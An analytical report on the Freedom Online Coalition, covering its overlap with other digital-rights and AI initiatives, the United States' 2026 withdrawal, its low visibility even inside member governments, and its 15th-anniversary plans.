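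Media Rights Agenda's *Freedom Online Coalition Welcomes UN Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that members of the Advisory Network for 2026–2028 and former members from the previous term endorsed the July statement. The article names no government as an endorser, although both it and CADE attribute the statement to "the Coalition" throughout. Governments may have helped draft the statement, as Switzerland had proposed, but that would not amount to signing it. On this evidence, the statement carries the authority of the coalition's outside advisers, not of its 41 member governments. The 2025 statement remains the latest AI text that member governments are known to have endorsed.

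## Does the coalition duplicate other initiatives, and is it too little known?

The Freedom Online Coalition partly duplicates the five other initiatives, since it shares most of its members and some of its subjects with them, but none of them does the same job. The complaint that too few people know about the coalition is better founded, as even some officials in member governments do not know about it.

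### Shared members

The table shows how many of the 41 members listed on the Freedom Online Coalition's April 2026 fact sheet take part in four of the other initiatives. It leaves out the Summit for Democracy, which had no fixed membership.

| Initiative | Coalition members taking part | Date of the list |
|---|---|---|
| **Declaration for the Future of the Internet** | 36 | Launch list of April 2022, plus later signatories on the European Commission's undated list |
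| **OECD AI Principles** | 32 | May 2024 |
| **Global Partnership on AI (GPAI)** | 32 | July 2024 |
| **Council of Europe AI convention** | 9 signed it themselves, and the EU's signature covers another 18 | Late October 2026 |

The overlap is greatest for the coalition's 18 EU members, which take part in all four. Their officials could discuss AI and human rights with one another without the coalition.

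Other members have fewer alternatives. Ghana, Mongolia and Tunisia are on none of the four lists. Cabo Verde, Kenya and the Maldives are only on the list for the Declaration, which created no standing body. The coalition offers these six governments regular contact with European and other diplomats, which the other initiatives in the table do not.

That benefit depends on whether they take part. In *Clarifying Goals, Revitalizing Means*, an evaluation the coalition commissioned, Morgan (2016) found that interviewees were concerned about inactive members. They cited poor government turnout at the 2015 conference in Mongolia, and Morgan noted that some countries lacked the resources to do more. No African member signed the coalition's 2025 AI statement or its 2026 statement on Iran.

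Shared membership is also partly deliberate. Jason Pielemeier, who handled the coalition at the US State Department from about 2014 to 2017, described it as one of several groups that like-minded governments built to coordinate in UN bodies where human rights are contentious. He was speaking at an event held shortly before the US chaired the coalition in 2023 and transcribed in the Atlantic Council's *Can the Freedom Online Coalition live up to its potential?*

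### Shared subjects

The best-known complaint about redundancy came from Peter Micek, general counsel of Access Now, on the day the Declaration for the Future of the Internet was launched in April 2022. He called it "redundant and distracting in many ways" from the work of the Freedom Online Coalition and the Internet Governance Forum. He contrasted their "robustly debated outputs" with the Declaration, which, as far as Access Now could tell, governments had written without consulting civil society. Access Now's *Empty promises?* still supported much of the Declaration's content, including its promise not to shut down the internet.

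Access Now had reason to prefer a forum that consulted groups like it. By December 2024 it had a seat on the coalition's Advisory Network and was helping Canada draft a statement on how the UN should involve people outside government in digital policy, according to the Freedom Online Coalition's *FOC Issues Joint Statement on the Future of the Multistakeholder Approach* (2024). Micek's criticism could still be right. The coalition was more than ten years old when the Declaration appeared, so if one of the two was redundant, it was more likely the Declaration.

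The December 2024 statement repeated the Declaration's support for multistakeholder internet governance. But the coalition could issue it during that year's Internet Governance Forum in Riyadh, with the backing of all 42 members at the time. The Declaration's signatories had no comparable way to respond to events together.

The coalition has also increased the overlap by taking on more subjects. Tatiana Tropina, a cybersecurity scholar at Leiden University and then a member of the Advisory Network, complained at the Atlantic Council event that the coalition kept adding issues such as AI and gender to its original ones, which she listed as cybersecurity, privacy and freedom of speech. She thought this was diluting older commitments. For example, coalition documents had once supported multistakeholder "internet governance" but now mostly referred to multistakeholder "cooperation", which she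 considered a weaker idea.

Members once had doubts about a broader agenda. In a survey for the Freedom Online Coalition's *Looking Back to Move Ahead* (2016), a review of its first five years, they scored 14 possible aims from 0 to 5. Coordinating on legal, economic and infrastructural obstacles to internet access came second to last, with an average of 3.3, possibly because such work fell outside the responsibilities of the officials who attended. One member's comment supports this explanation. Ten years later, the coalition's plans cover AI and digital public infrastructure, subjects on which other ministries and organisations often have more expertise.

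### Different functions

The five other initiatives set standards, make law, do applied research or collect pledges. The coalition's distinctive job is to keep foreign ministries in regular contact about human rights online. As part of this, its Support Unit maintains a list of the officials responsible for internet freedom in each government, which DFRLab considers one of the unit's more important tasks because diplomats change posts so often.

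Konstantinos Komaitis, an internet policy specialist, called the coalition the only alliance explicitly committed to defending human rights and openness online. In his view, it exists to build norms, coordinate diplomatic pressure and give political cover to activists in hostile countries. Komaitis (2026), in *Trump Ends America's Leadership on Internet Freedom*, also credited it with a major role during Iran's 2022 internet shutdown. He wrote that members had together pressed technology companies to provide satellite links and tools to get around the blackout.

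Komaitis sits on the coalition's Advisory Network, according to TechRadar's *Americans should be concerned*, so he is not a detached observer. He also makes a stronger claim about Iran than Linzer and Bhatia (2026), who wrote in *The U.S. Heel Turn on International Cooperation* only that the United States had led a statement condemning the shutdown and that every member had endorsed it. The coalition clearly spoke out, but it is less clear that it caused companies to act.

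Linzer and Bhatia of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a Washington advocacy group, gave a better example of what the coalition adds. Russia proposed a global treaty on cybercrime in 2017, and civil society groups feared that governments would use it to suppress dissent. During the negotiations, coalition members publicly committed to protecting human rights in the text. The Advisory Network gave outside experts a way to lobby government representatives directly, which they might not otherwise have had.

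The UN adopted the treaty in December 2024. Linzer and Bhatia called it a disappointing compromise but argued that it would have been worse without a counterweight to Russia and its allies. The coalition was only one of the places where that counterweight formed, so its share of the credit is impossible to measure. But none of the five other initiatives was designed for this kind of work.

The groups that work most like the Freedom Online Coalition deal with other subjects. They include the Media Freedom Coalition and the Community of Democracies, which Pielemeier named as a model. Morgan compared the coalition with the Community of Democracies and four other organisations, and found that all five could, at least in principle, impose consequences on members that broke their commitments. In the Open Government Partnership, for instance, each government must publish an action plan and accept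 independent reports on its progress. The coalition had nothing similar. It can now expel members, but DFRLab reported in 2022 that it had never done so.

The Freedom Online Coalition's *Program of Action 2026* (2026) treats several of these organisations as partners, listing the Media Freedom Coalition, the Open Government Partnership, the OECD and the Council of Europe as "complementary coalitions and organisations". It also proposes sharing information, organising events and possibly issuing joint texts with regional bodies such as the African Union and the EU.

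The plan does not mention the Summit for Democracy or the Declaration, which have no secretariats to work with, or GPAI, which is now part of the OECD. A more serious weakness is that the plan sets no specific project or deadline for any of the four partners it names. The 2016 review had already recommended working with the Open Government Partnership.

### Why did the United States leave?

President Donald Trump ordered the United States to leave the coalition on 7 January 2026, along with 34 other non-UN organisations and 31 UN bodies. The decision followed the secretary of state's review of all the international organisations the country belonged to. In the memorandum, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), Trump wrote that remaining in any of the 66 was contrary to US interests. He did not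 mention redundancy or give a reason specific to the coalition.

The administration did cite redundancy in its wider explanation. It described the listed bodies as "redundant in their scope, mismanaged, unnecessary, wasteful, poorly run", captured by hostile interests or a threat to US sovereignty, according to Just Security's *U.S. Withdrawal from International Cyber Organizations Weakens Global Cooperation Against Cyber Threats*. Because the list uses "or", the coalition could have been included for any one of these reasons. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, added that such organisations were often "dominated by progressive ideology", as reported in TechRadar's *US withdraws from internet freedom bodies it deems "wasteful, ineffective and harmful"*.

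The withdrawal is weak evidence that the coalition duplicates other groups, because the administration named no organisation that did the same work. It also left the OECD, the most obvious candidate on AI, off the list of bodies to quit.

Just Security suggested other motives but acknowledged that it was speculating. The administration had already left the UN Human Rights Council, opposed most restrictions on AI and believed that efforts against disinformation targeted conservatives. The coalition worked on all these subjects from a different point of view, but it also opposed online censorship, which the administration said it wanted to fight.

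The United States gave formal notice on 10 February in a letter to Switzerland. The Freedom Online Coalition (2026) responded that it regretted the decision, would continue its work and remained open to "re-engagement with the United States in the future".

Just Security expected the US departure to weaken the coalition significantly. Komaitis thought the coalition would survive and might even benefit from being less exposed to US politics, but expected its statements to carry less weight without a member that had influence over trade, security and aid.

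Another concern is that the Support Unit depends on voluntary contributions. According to DFRLab, the United States was one of only eight governments that funded its 2022–2023 budget. DFRLab did not give the US share, but the 2022 budget was just over $625,000, so even a modest contribution would matter.

### Who knows about the coalition?

Complaints about the coalition's low profile go back at least to Morgan's evaluation. She interviewed 10 government representatives and 20 people from civil society, business, universities and elsewhere, and consulted another 14 at the Internet Governance Forum in Brazil. They broadly supported the coalition's existence but complained of unclear aims and few tangible results. Rebecca MacKinnon, who then ran a project that ranked technology companies on digital rights, told her that journalists covering the subject had "probably not heard of the FOC".

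By 2022 little seemed to have changed. DFRLab wrote that people regularly described the coalition as "a conceptually important body with disappointing impact". Some who called for a new alliance of democracies on technology overlooked it, and others dismissed it. Obscurity can lead to duplication, because people who do not know a group exists may propose another like it. But obscurity does not explain the Declaration, because US officials already knew the coalition well.

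The Atlantic Council called its event on the coalition "The democratic tech alliance you've never heard of". Tropina told the audience that the coalition was little known even within member governments. One ministry would deliver the coalition's message at an internet governance meeting while another said something quite different at a foreign policy event. When she asked officials whether they knew what their country had signed up to, some had never heard of the coalition and others did not know about the statement in question.

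Even insiders can lose track of how many members the coalition has. In 2023 Allie Funk of Freedom House, a US group that monitors political freedom, told a session of the Internet Governance Forum that it had 27, then corrected herself to 38. "Bad advisory network member", she joked, according to the transcript in IGF's *The State of Global Internet Freedom, Thirteen Years On* (2023).

Another speaker, Emilie Pradichit, who runs a human rights organisation in Thailand, reportedly said that the coalition was known mainly to digital rights groups in Washington. She said it should consult people elsewhere, since many of them cannot get visas for meetings in Europe or the United States. This comes from an AI-generated summary, Digital Watch's *The State of Global Internet Freedom, Thirteen Years On* (2023), so her exact words may differ. The coalition has raised a similar concern itself, and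 its plan for 2026 includes more work with governments and civil society in the global South.

### Influence among diplomats

A group that works through private diplomacy can be useful without being well known. The government representatives Morgan interviewed cited better diplomatic coordination more often than any other benefit of membership. Interviewees outside government did not mention it, because this work is usually off the record. Even outsiders who sat on the coalition's working groups could not see it.

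Morgan also asked her 30 interviewees to rate eight of the coalition's activities from 1 to 5. They rated published statements lowest, with an average of 3.43, and working groups with outside experts highest, with 4.38. Work through diplomatic networks at the UN scored 3.85. Government representatives rated the statements higher than company representatives did (3.75 against 2.75), although only four company representatives took part.

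The members' survey of 2016 gave a similar picture. Twenty-eight governments rated what they got out of the coalition on a scale from 0 to 5:

- making more governments aware of human rights online, or involved in the issue: 4.0;
- support for their own leadership on the subject: 3.8;
- diplomatic coordination with like-minded governments: 3.7;
- building international norms: 2.8.

Yet 79% of respondents wanted the coalition to develop norms, for example through joint statements. They may have hoped that the statements would become more useful, or valued them more for the world at large than for themselves. The figures are ten years old and come from governments that had chosen to join, so they measure what members valued rather than what the coalition achieved. The Freedom Online Coalition (2021) produced another review for its tenth anniversary, but it described how the coalition had developed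 and did not evaluate its results.

Some evidence suggests that coalition texts reach other governments. Tropina said the coalition had appeared in a G7 communiqué in 2022, and non-members endorsed its surveillance principles the following year. In December 2024, Global Affairs Canada's *Freedom Online Coalition issues joint statement* (2024) reproduced the statement on the UN for a Canadian audience. This is weak evidence of the coalition's wider influence, because Canada had led the drafting.

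There is less evidence that the coalition changes what members do at home. The best example dates from the years after Edward Snowden, a former US intelligence contractor, revealed the extent of US surveillance in 2013. Pielemeier recalled that the coalition gave him a reason to approach parts of the US government that he would not normally have dealt with. Senior officials from the Justice Department and the office that oversees US intelligence agencies answered questions from one of the coalition's working groups, and the Dutch and British governments arranged similar exchanges. He said the effort faded as priorities changed.

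At the coalition's conference in Costa Rica in October 2016, MacKinnon credited members with advancing the principle that human rights apply online, but pointed out that nothing committed governments "even to consider" the working groups' recommendations, let alone carry them out. Consent of the Networked's *Remarks to the Freedom Online Conference opening session* (2016), the text of her speech, proposes national action plans and indicators to measure each member's progress. The 2026 Program of Action promises briefings and training to encourage members to use existing statements, but does not require them to report whether they have done so.

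Tropina's complaint therefore matters more than MacKinnon's about the press. Diplomats don't need press coverage to coordinate at the UN, but they can't make their governments keep promises that the responsible ministries have never heard of.

### The fifteenth anniversary

The Steering Committee took up some of these problems in February 2026, according to the Freedom Online Coalition's minutes. Switzerland proposed using the coalition's 15th anniversary, in December, to clarify its future "value proposition", meaning what would make governments want to join and take part. The chair also wanted to increase the coalition's impact and visibility. Other members suggested inviting ministers and holding the event alongside the Internet Governance Forum, where more people would notice it. They also stressed the need to show prospective members what they would gain by joining.

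Switzerland outlined two possible results: an anniversary statement and a practical way to help governments involve outsiders in digital policy, which might include guidance, training or funding. By April the plan had become a high-level joint statement on the state of internet freedom and a set of "practical resources" for members. The Freedom Online Coalition's *15th Year Anniversary* (2026) page did not mention funding.

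The first regional discussion took place in Abidjan, Côte d'Ivoire, in April. The coalition planned others in Zambia and at a European conference in May, and a public consultation online. It intended to launch the statement and the resources in December 2026, at its last strategy meeting of the year. Another statement would be more of the type of work that Morgan's interviewees rated lowest. The practical resources could do more for the coalition's standing inside member governments, if they reach officials beyond the foreign ministries.
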